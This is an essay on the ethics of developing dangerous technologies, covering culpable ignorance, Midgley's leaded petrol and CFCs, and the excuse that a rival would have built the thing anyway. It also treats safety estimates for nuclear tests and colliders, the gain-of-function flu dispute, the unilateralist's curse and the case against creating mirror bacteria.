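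Holly Smith's earlier paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) examines cases where people do harm because they failed to inform themselves. In one example, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving the baby a high concentration of oxygen. He sincerely believes he is helping, because he hasn't read a recent issue of his medical journal that explained the danger. Smith calls his failure to read the journal a *benighting act*, meaning an act that leaves someone ignorant, and the treatment an *unwitting* wrongful act.

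The doctor is to blame for not reading his journal. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the baby's injury, partly because of moral luck. Another doctor may have skipped the same issue and never treated a premature baby. If ignorance fully excuses the later act, the two doctors are equally to blame. Otherwise the first doctor is more to blame, and that difference depends on which patients he happened to treat.

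A developer's ignorance of a danger may result from a decision to cancel a study, leave a worried engineer off a committee, or ask the lawyers to make sure nobody writes anything down. These decisions are easier to judge than a sincere failure of imagination, because the person making them usually suspects a danger. Someone who suspects a danger and avoids learning about it comes close to recklessness.

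Chappell argues that if acting rightly were the goal, people could achieve it by becoming so incompetent that morality demanded very little of them. The same problem arises when developers try to stay innocent by avoiding foresight. A laboratory could dismiss everyone able to recognise a danger and then truthfully report that its remaining staff foresaw none, but its neighbours would be no safer.

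### Midgley's two inventions

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped create two products that did enormous damage. His career is a useful test because people could foresee the harm from only one of them.

In 1921, while working for General Motors, Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Lead was already known to be poisonous. In October 1922, before the new petrol went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that it could endanger the public. Early in 1923, Midgley took time off to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Midgley then washed his hands in the additive and breathed its vapour in front of reporters to try to show that it was safe.

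Midgley's defenders could point out that the evidence about exhaust fumes was weaker than the evidence about factories. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. But it had studied people for only a short time, and it called for further research, most of which the industry then paid for. Midgley also knew that alcohol could reduce knocking, so the benefit of lead was only its advantage over the alternatives, mainly that it was cheap, effective in tiny amounts and easy to patent. Judged on the evidence, he was reckless towards the workers, and there is a strong case that selling leaded petrol was at least negligent towards the public.

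In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues were looking for a safer refrigerator gas, since those then in use were often toxic or flammable and leaks sometimes killed people. They found one, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), that was neither. At a demonstration in 1930, Midgley inhaled some and used it to blow out a candle. This time he was not misleading his audience, because the gas was safe to have in a kitchen.

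The harm came from the same stability that made CFCs safe. They don't break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light releases their chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, thirty years after Midgley died. As late as 1973, James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

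So releasing CFCs was wrong in the fact-relative sense but permissible in the evidence-relative sense. A very thoughtful chemist in 1930 might have asked where a gas that never breaks down would end up, but nobody then could have measured such tiny traces in the air or known what they would do there.

Manufacturers lost this excuse gradually. After 1974 they had a specific warning, and each year they continued production was a new decision made with new evidence. The episode also changed what later chemists should foresee. Anyone who now plans to release large amounts of a chemical that doesn't break down has good reason to find out where it goes, even without a theory about what harm it might do.

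### "Someone else would have built it"

Developers often also make the excuse that somebody else would have built the same thing if they had refused. Midgley might have said that another chemist would soon have tried lead.

A developer may argue that a rival would have built the technology anyway. If the rival would have built it more carelessly, a careful laboratory can reduce the risk by building it first. If the rival would have built exactly the same thing, the developer can say at most that refusing would have made no difference.

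Refusing to develop a harmful technology usually makes some difference, even if someone else is likely to build it. Suppose that a technology will kill 1,000 people and there is a 90% chance that someone else will build it. Refusing still prevents 100 expected deaths. Even if a rival is certain to succeed, he may take another five years, and refusing prevents the deaths that the technology would have caused in that time. A developer who joins in may also train people who later work for the rival, or make the project look respectable. Developers also tend to judge these effects badly, because it is convenient for them to believe that refusing would make no difference.

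Sometimes one firm's refusal would change nothing. Suppose ten firms are each able and willing to build a technology that will kill 1,000 people if even one of them builds it. Each firm can truthfully say that the other nine would have gone ahead without it. But if this excuse is valid, all ten can build the technology and 1,000 people can die without any firm having done wrong, even though the firms could have prevented every death by refusing together. A consequentialist can say that the firms ought to agree not to build it, and that each ought to help bring about that agreement. A deontologist can condemn each firm more directly, just as a hired killer is guilty even if the client could have hired someone else.

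The excuse that another firm would have sold the device anyway also affects judgments of wrongness and compensation differently. It may sometimes show that a developer's choice did little more harm than refusing would have. But the firm that sold the device still took the money and hurt the victims, and it would be odd if they lost their claim because other firms were willing to hurt them.

When developers justify their work by the threat of a rival, they have to keep checking that the threat still exists. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, which was a reasonable fear in 1942. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left. His leaving saved nobody, because the others finished the bomb without him. But his reason for working on it had gone, and most of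 his colleagues, who had started with the same reason, stayed.

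## Estimating the risk in practice

Developers can act on foresight only if somebody can estimate the risk. In *Objectively evil technology*, Sandberg admits that this can be hard and expects that putting his principle into practice "will be a nightmare". The physicists on the bomb project that Rotblat left had already faced an extreme version of this problem when they tried to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

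### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 about eight physicists were discussing bomb designs at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what the heat of an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, told Horgan the story in 1991 (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely".

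Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two of them and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in a 1946 report. A fire spreads only if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than they cool, so they compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away. When they didn't know a value, they assumed one that made the fire more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that nuclei react nearly every time they meet, although experiments with other particles suggested that reactions were much rarer.

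Even on those assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reports that at 11 billion kelvins, hundreds of times hotter than a real bomb, the reactions would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost. At ten times that temperature, the air would still lose about twice as much energy as it gained, but no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to nearly that temperature.

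Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they ended by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström cites this sentence as evidence that the people in charge of the first test in July 1945 went ahead without knowing that it was safe. But the report came out the year after the test, so it is weak evidence of what they knew at the time. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the test was safe.

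Compton's limit of three in a million is the most famous number in this story and the least reliable. It comes from an interview with him that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She added that the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth was slightly less. With some 2.4 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at Compton's limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in *three million*, a ninth as large, but the passage Yiu quotes from her article has three in one million. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The 1946 report supports neither figure, because it compares amounts of energy and gives no odds.

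Bethe's public statements became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

By then, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had gone over the question again and reached the same answer he had. They also pointed out that some stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have had billions of years to burn it, yet astronomers have never seen it react at the rate a fire in the atmosphere would need.

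But "impossible" here means impossible if the physics is right, and bomb physicists sometimes got the physics wrong. In March 1954, they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of the lithium in the bomb. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

### When the safety argument is wrong

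Castle Bravo is one of the examples that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use in *Probing the Improbable* to show a general weakness in estimates of very small risks. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance *assuming that the calculation is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

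P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expert's report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Readers have to estimate for themselves how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe would be if it were.

Suppose the report claims a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The total is

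0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

The correction matters only when the claimed risk is tiny. If the report had estimated the risk at 10%, the same doubts would hardly change that estimate. The doubts also raise a very low estimate much more often than they lower it, because it is already close to zero.

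One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that a paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may have fewer of them than medicine.

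They suggest looking for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's *theory* failed when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The Castle Bravo physicists understood the theory but left something out of their *model*. And NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a slip in *calculation*, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument is sound only if all three parts are. With invented figures of 99.9% for the theory, 99% for the model and 99.5% for the calculations, the chance that the whole argument holds is

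0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 98.4%

which leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw, though no single part looked weak.

### The collider case

One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider that Kent examined was flawed. Physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, yet the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions often destroyed planets, any remaining observers would be on planets that had survived by luck. The Earth's survival is therefore not enough to show that the collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. This supported the physicists' conclusion, but the collider had by then been running for five years on the flawed argument.

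Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the bigger machine at CERN near Geneva, mostly feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied in 2008 with an argument in layers:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once.
- If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped some of them, with no ill effect.
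- If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer is there in case the one before it fails. If each of the three layers had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. But the layers may not be independent. If they all relied on the same assumption, and it had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false, the chance of joint failure would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

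Ord and colleagues then ask how low the remaining risk must be to be acceptable. Suppose people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Ord and colleagues count 6.5 billion people as alive, so the chance that the safety argument is flawed and a catastrophe follows must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They say that hardly anyone has a good idea of that probability, and that it would be bold to set it so low without an argument. They conclude that the safety report shouldn't be the last word, although they expected the collider to start anyway.

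The main objection to this reasoning is that it seems to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with certainty that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel. This answer works for pencils and for many of the tiny probabilities that troubled Häggström. It works less well for the collider, because physicists had described how running it might destroy the Earth, and nobody had described how leaving it off might.

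A better defence of the collider starts from the second half of the formula, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Even if a physicist has miscalculated how fast black holes evaporate, the collider still has to make one, and the black hole has to stay in the Earth and grow quickly. If each of these three conditions has a 1-in-100 chance given a flaw in the published argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million instead of 0.15%. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the expected toll is less than one death. Someone would have to defend those figures, and the defence could also contain mistakes, but Ord and colleagues asked for this kind of further work. The collider's years of safe running add very little evidence of safety, because people would expect the same record if the risk had been one in a million.

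Their argument does show that some very small probability estimates are worthless. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that he had made a mistake, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if he had, the true risk would be 10²⁸ times as high as his figure. By the same reasoning, no single calculation can be reliable enough to show that a collider meets a limit as strict as Kent's, which is about one in a million billion per year. A regulator who adopted his limit would have to ask for several independent arguments and would still have to guess how independent they were.

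### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

The risk from research on dangerous pathogens is harder to estimate than the risk from colliders, because it depends largely on how people behave rather than on physical laws. Scientists have published estimates that differ by a factor of tens of millions.

*Gain-of-function* research here means research that aims to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, or that scientists expect to have that effect. In 2012 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, published papers on strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though doctors may have missed many mild cases.

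The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby called for a halt to such work in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). According to a summary quoted in Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), they estimated that each year of work in one high-containment laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The summary gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, but the lower figure should be 200, which is 0.01% of 2 million.

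American laboratories that handled the most dangerous agents reported four staff infections at this level of containment in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. To estimate the probability of an uncontrolled outbreak, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start one.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied that these figures describe an average laboratory, not his own in Rotterdam. He reduced them step by step and concluded that an infection that spread to someone else would start in his laboratory less than once every 33 billion years, which he compared with the planet's age of 5 billion years.

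His estimate is about 40 million times lower than theirs. The reductions in this table, multiplied together, account for the whole difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) challenged every one of these reductions in their *Reply*.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower figure | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to his laboratory | About 14 | A record of no cases is compatible with a real risk, and people with access may spend little time inside |
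| Better equipment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | Many workers in the original figures were also vaccinated, so this counts the benefit twice |
| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 | Somebody has to notice the accident |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, if the treatment works at all |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and staff may infect others before anyone knows |
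| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Scientists did the experiments to learn about the danger to people |

The objection to the first row is stronger than it looks. When an event has not been seen in n trials, statisticians commonly take 3/n as the highest rate consistent with the record. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, that is about 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

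The largest problem, however, is that multiplying the factors assumes Fouchier's safeguards fail independently, when a single mistake could defeat nearly all of them. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three accidents in which staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or didn't know what was in it. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions, and the first laboratory's cabinets couldn't protect them. If such a mistake happened even once in a million years, it would be a far greater danger than everything in Fouchier's estimate.

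Fouchier is right that a careful laboratory is safer than an average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that an estimate should allow for this. They would leave the size of the allowance to impartial assessors. But his final figure can't be right for the same reason that 10⁻⁴⁰ can't. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that his argument is sound, and thinks that if it isn't, the true risk is the *lowest* that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, 0.01% a year. The total is then

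0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or one in a million per year, which is about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. With 2 million deaths in a pandemic, that means two expected deaths a year from one laboratory, and with 1.4 billion deaths it means 1,400.

The US government commissioned an independent assessment from Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in all American research of this kind at between 0.002% and 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That paper doubles the figures to include deliberate misuse and multiplies them by four to include other countries. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or one pandemic every 125 to 6,250 years. The upper estimate is 50 times the lower one, a much narrower range than a factor of 40 million.

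### What the experiments might be good for

Supporters of the ferret experiments hoped the results would help people recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines early. Fouchier adds that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. That is probably true, but the risk of a natural pandemic justifies the added risk from the research only if the research reduces the natural risk.

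Selgelid reports that critics doubt that making flu strains in the laboratory helps prepare for a pandemic. They argue that a natural pandemic strain may differ from the laboratory ones, that surveillance is too weak to detect it in time, and that companies are unlikely to make vaccines before it appears. The flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a genetic feature that experts treat as a warning sign, so someone watching for that feature might have missed the virus.

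Much of the dispute is about how well ferrets predict what would happen in people. Fouchier thinks his strains would probably spread less well in people, which lowers the risk. But if ferrets are a poor guide, the experiments are also a poor guide to which natural strains are dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose, for example, that only one in four strains from such experiments would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter, which they think would still be far too high, and three out of four warnings based on the results would be false. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who support the research, argue that anyone who doubts the benefits because ferrets aren't people should doubt the risks too. Both arguments are fair, so each side should trust ferrets as much when estimating the risks as when estimating the benefits.

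Even a real benefit may not count for much if people could get it more safely. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Alison Galvani take this condition from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on human beings that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. They extend the Code's protection from the people in an experiment to everyone the experiment might endanger. On that view, the benefit of a risky project is only what it adds beyond the best safe alternative. This can be a small part of what its supporters claim, although Casadevall and his colleagues argue that no alternative could have proved that H5N1 can spread between mammals.

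### Selgelid's criteria and American policy

The US National Institutes of Health asked Selgelid, who had written about dual use with Miller, for an ethical analysis of this research. He proposed eight considerations:

- *Research imperative:* how important is the question?
- *Proportionality:* can people reasonably expect an answer, and benefits that outweigh the risks?
- *Minimisation of risks:* could a safer study do as much good, and have the scientists taken reasonable precautions?
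- *Manageability of risks:* could people control the harm if something went wrong?
- *Justice:* do the people who bear the risks also stand to benefit, and would anyone compensate them?
- *Democracy:* does the decision reflect the public's values and its attitude to risk?
- *Evidence:* how good is the information about all of this?
- *International engagement:* do other countries accept the research?

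Under Selgelid's approach, a study does better or worse on each point and falls somewhere on a range from praiseworthy to unacceptable, rather than passing or failing. This suits a subject in which estimates differ so much, because a committee can often agree that one design is safer than another without agreeing how dangerous either is. But a funder must eventually approve or reject the study, and Selgelid gives no weights for deciding when, for example, an important question makes up for an unjust distribution of risk. A committee using Sandberg's tests has to reach a verdict, so its members discover their disagreement sooner.

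Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The US government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for the riskiest projects. Reviewers had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well, which is close to asking whether the benefits are commensurate with the risks.

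The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and to end such funding in countries such as China and Iran. The order applies to research that could have "significant societal consequences", so officials have to decide what "significant" means, as does anyone applying Sandberg's tests.

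### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for more evidence could settle some of these disputes, but by the time a technology's effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Like Winner, he held that a technology is easiest to change while it is new. But that is also when its effects are hardest to foresee.

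Midgley's refrigerator gas followed this pattern. In 1930 manufacturers could have chosen another gas at little cost, but they had no reason to. By 1974 they had one, but refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world relied on CFCs. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to stop it, so the dilemma makes control difficult but not impossible.

Estimating the risk is a particular problem for Sandberg's tests, since "predictably" requires foresight. A test that required precise estimates would produce results when they were least useful.

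Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and making choices that people can correct easily, while watching for signs of trouble. This is sensible for a refrigerator gas, but it offers much less protection against an existential catastrophe, which nobody could correct. Knowledge is also hard to take back, as Forge said of weapon designs. When American advisers first reviewed the ferret papers, they recommended leaving out the details, and later they approved revised versions in full. If the details had been published first, the advisers could not have made them secret again. For dangers of this kind, people have to decide early and on poor evidence, because a later decision may not make a difference.

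### The most optimistic laboratory

Differences between estimates cause a further problem when several developers can act separately. Suppose a technology really has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and everyone agrees its benefits would justify a risk of at most 2%. Five laboratories honestly estimate the risk.

| Laboratory | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Build |
| B | 2.5% | Don't build |
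| C | 3% | Don't build |
| D | 3.5% | Don't build |
| E | 5% | Don't build |

The laboratories' estimates are exactly right on average, and four of the five make the right decision. But the technology still gets developed, because laboratory A builds it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. The most optimistic party determines the outcome, and its estimate of the risk is usually too low.

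The danger grows with the number of laboratories. If each has an independent 16% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one of five does so is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

and with twenty laboratories it is 97%. Nobody has to be greedy or careless for this to happen.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that each developer should give some weight to what the others think, for instance by sharing evidence or taking a vote. If the five laboratories agreed to build only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall from 58% to about 3%. A laboratory that can't consult the others can still learn from what they do. If several capable rivals have left alone a technology that looks worth building, they may have seen a danger that the laboratory has missed.

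Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem. If the technology were safe enough to build, and each laboratory had a 16% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, there would be a 58% chance that at least one blocked it. A veto makes more sense when building an unsafe technology would be much worse than going without a safe one, as it would be if the unsafe technology killed everyone.

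Voting also works only if the laboratories make different mistakes. If all five stand to profit, or all rely on the same flawed safety paper, they may all underestimate the risk, and a majority will then vote to proceed. This is a practical argument, apart from fairness, for Selgelid's democratic and international criteria. Outsiders may know less about the subject, but they are less likely to share the laboratories' mistakes.

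### When a disputed risk is predictable

Fouchier and his critics disagree by a factor of 40 million about the size of the risk, but they agree that making the virus adds some, since a virus that nobody has made can't escape. Sandberg's tests require the increase in risk to be predictable and also substantial or significant. The wide range of estimates makes the size of the increase uncertain, but not whether there is one.

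People often have to make decisions even when their risk estimates are poor. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but postponing the decision until they did would also have been a choice. A laboratory that keeps working while experts disagree about the risk has in effect accepted the lower estimate.

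If all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the limit people have set, the disagreement between them doesn't affect the decision. If the limit falls between them, people have to weight the estimates by credibility, and the highest credible estimate will usually have the most influence. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Someone who gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure a 5% chance of being right, and Fouchier's a 95% chance, gets a combined estimate of five in a million, which is over the limit. To get below it, they would have to be more than 99% sure of Fouchier's figure.

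This could reward exaggeration, since a campaigner can always invent a higher number. An estimate should therefore count only if it describes how the harm would happen and has some evidence behind it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate qualifies because laboratory workers do catch the diseases they study. The fear of igniting the atmosphere also qualified in 1942, when Teller could describe the reaction and nobody had yet calculated its energy losses. It stopped qualifying once several lines of evidence had ruled the reaction out. Someone who still gives it a one-in-a-million chance needs to explain which line of evidence is wrong.

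By that standard, the risk from the ferret experiments was predictable. They fit the disvalue test better than the existential-risk test, because even 1.4 billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive. At the low end of the worldwide estimate, a pandemic that killed 2 million people would mean 320 expected deaths a year. That is a significant number for a small field of research, but whether the research is justified also depends on its benefits. If natural flu pandemics killed 100,000 people in an average year, and the research could reduce that by 1%, it would save 1,000 lives a year and might well be worth doing. If safer studies could achieve nine-tenths of that reduction, the risky ones would save only 100 more lives a year, fewer than the 320 deaths expected from them, and would not be worth doing.

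## Mirror bacteria: the tests applied before the technology exists

Lipsitch and Inglesby could base their estimate for the ferret experiments on a record of laboratory accidents. No such record exists for mirror bacteria, because nobody has made any. This makes it hard to apply a test that requires a predictable risk. But the test could also do the most good at this stage, since people can abandon a technology most easily before anyone has built it.

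### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but are mirror images of each other. Chemists call this property *chirality*, or handedness. Living things can respond to the two forms very differently. In *Mirror Microbes*, Roberts gives the example of carvone, which smells of mint in one form and of caraway in the other.

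Life on Earth mostly uses only one of the two mirror-image forms of each molecule. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. The molecules that digest food or recognise germs are shaped to fit these forms, so they often can't act on the mirror versions. Mirror-image glucose, for example, tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because our enzymes can't break it down.

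A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. With suitable food and no other life around, it would grow as an ordinary bacterium does. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once. Only people could create one, and they probably won't be able to for at least a decade.

### The warning of December 2024

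In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*, and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, write that most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Their argument has five main steps:

1. *Food.* Some nutrients have no handedness, and many natural environments, including animals' bodies, contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow.
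2. *Infection.* Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and the gut, and the immune system usually clears them. It might barely respond to mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked.
3. *Range.* The defences of other animals and of plants also seem to depend on handedness, so one bacterium might infect a great many species.
4. *Spread.* The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to consume them.
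5. *No remedy.* People might develop new drugs and resistant crops, but they couldn't protect every forest and ocean.

The fourth step is less obvious than it looks. Mirror bacteria would also have a handicap, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides on the group's findings, describes them as reproducing somewhat more slowly than ordinary bacteria but dying at a much lower rate.

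Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond, 100 new ones appear each day and predators and viruses kill 100, so the population stays the same. If 100 mirror bacteria produced only 50 new ones a day but lost 20, they would increase by 30% a day and double in under three days. If hunger cut the new ones to 15 a day, they would die out. So whether mirror bacteria spread would depend heavily on how well they could feed themselves outside a laboratory.

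Scientists could try to make mirror bacteria depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. Adamala and colleagues therefore conclude that mirror organisms, even with such safeguards, "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

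### Is the risk predictable?

The existential-risk test requires a foreseeable increase in risk, not a foreseeable catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues say that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. That alone would be too weak, since nobody can strictly rule out that even an ordinary act will lead to catastrophe. But they also explain how the harm would happen, and they have evidence for parts of that explanation. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to recognise an invader, and they don't reliably cause the body to make antibodies.

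Nobody can safely get direct evidence about a whole mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that some of the feared effects can't be confirmed without creating the bacteria. If "predictably" required such confirmation, the test would permit the technology until it was too late to stop it.

People can still test parts of the argument, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Adamala and colleagues suggest such studies, as long as no one makes mirror bacteria to do them, so evidence could still meet the condition set by their "unless". If immune cells vigorously attacked a wide range of mirror molecules, that would be a good reason to lower the estimate of the risk.

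The baseline is also unusually simple to choose, because this risk is zero as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium. The excuse that a careless rival would otherwise make one first is weak, since Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman knew of no researchers trying to do so when they wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025).

### Is it substantial?

Experts have no agreed probability of catastrophe, but we can work out what different estimates would imply. Suppose somebody makes a mirror bacterium that can live in the wild. The chance that it kills everyone is the chance that it gets out, times the chance that it then spreads around the world, times the chance that it then kills everyone. If each chance is 10%, the result is 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths, while at 1% each it is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb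 tests, three in a million, falls between these results.

The lower estimate is hard to defend. If mirror bacteria spread around the world, defences based on handedness would have failed in nature, and people should then worry more about their own defences. Someone who put the chances of escape and spread at 1% each might reasonably put the last step at 20%, which raises the result to 1 in 50,000. A 1% chance of escape is also low over many decades, since other laboratories could copy the work and someone could release the bacteria deliberately.

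Mirror bacteria could cause an existential catastrophe even if infection didn't kill everyone, because the survivors might never rebuild if crops failed and ecosystems collapsed. The bacterium might instead infect only a few species or survive only in certain places. Adamala and colleagues think even this milder outcome could do unprecedented and irreversible harm, which would fall under the disvalue test.

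So the increase in risk is substantial on most estimates that take the mechanism seriously. Someone who insists on an estimate of one in a million could still deny this, and their verdict would then depend on the benefits.

### The benefit that counts

Mirror molecules can be very useful because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system reacts only weakly to them. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Mirror bacteria could in theory produce such drugs, as ordinary bacteria already produce ordinary proteins.

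Manufacturers can make etelcalcetide without mirror bacteria. According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror life has few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition, and better methods of chemical synthesis could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. Scientists have also suggested using mirror bacteria as living treatments, but the WHO considers it unclear whether that would ever work.

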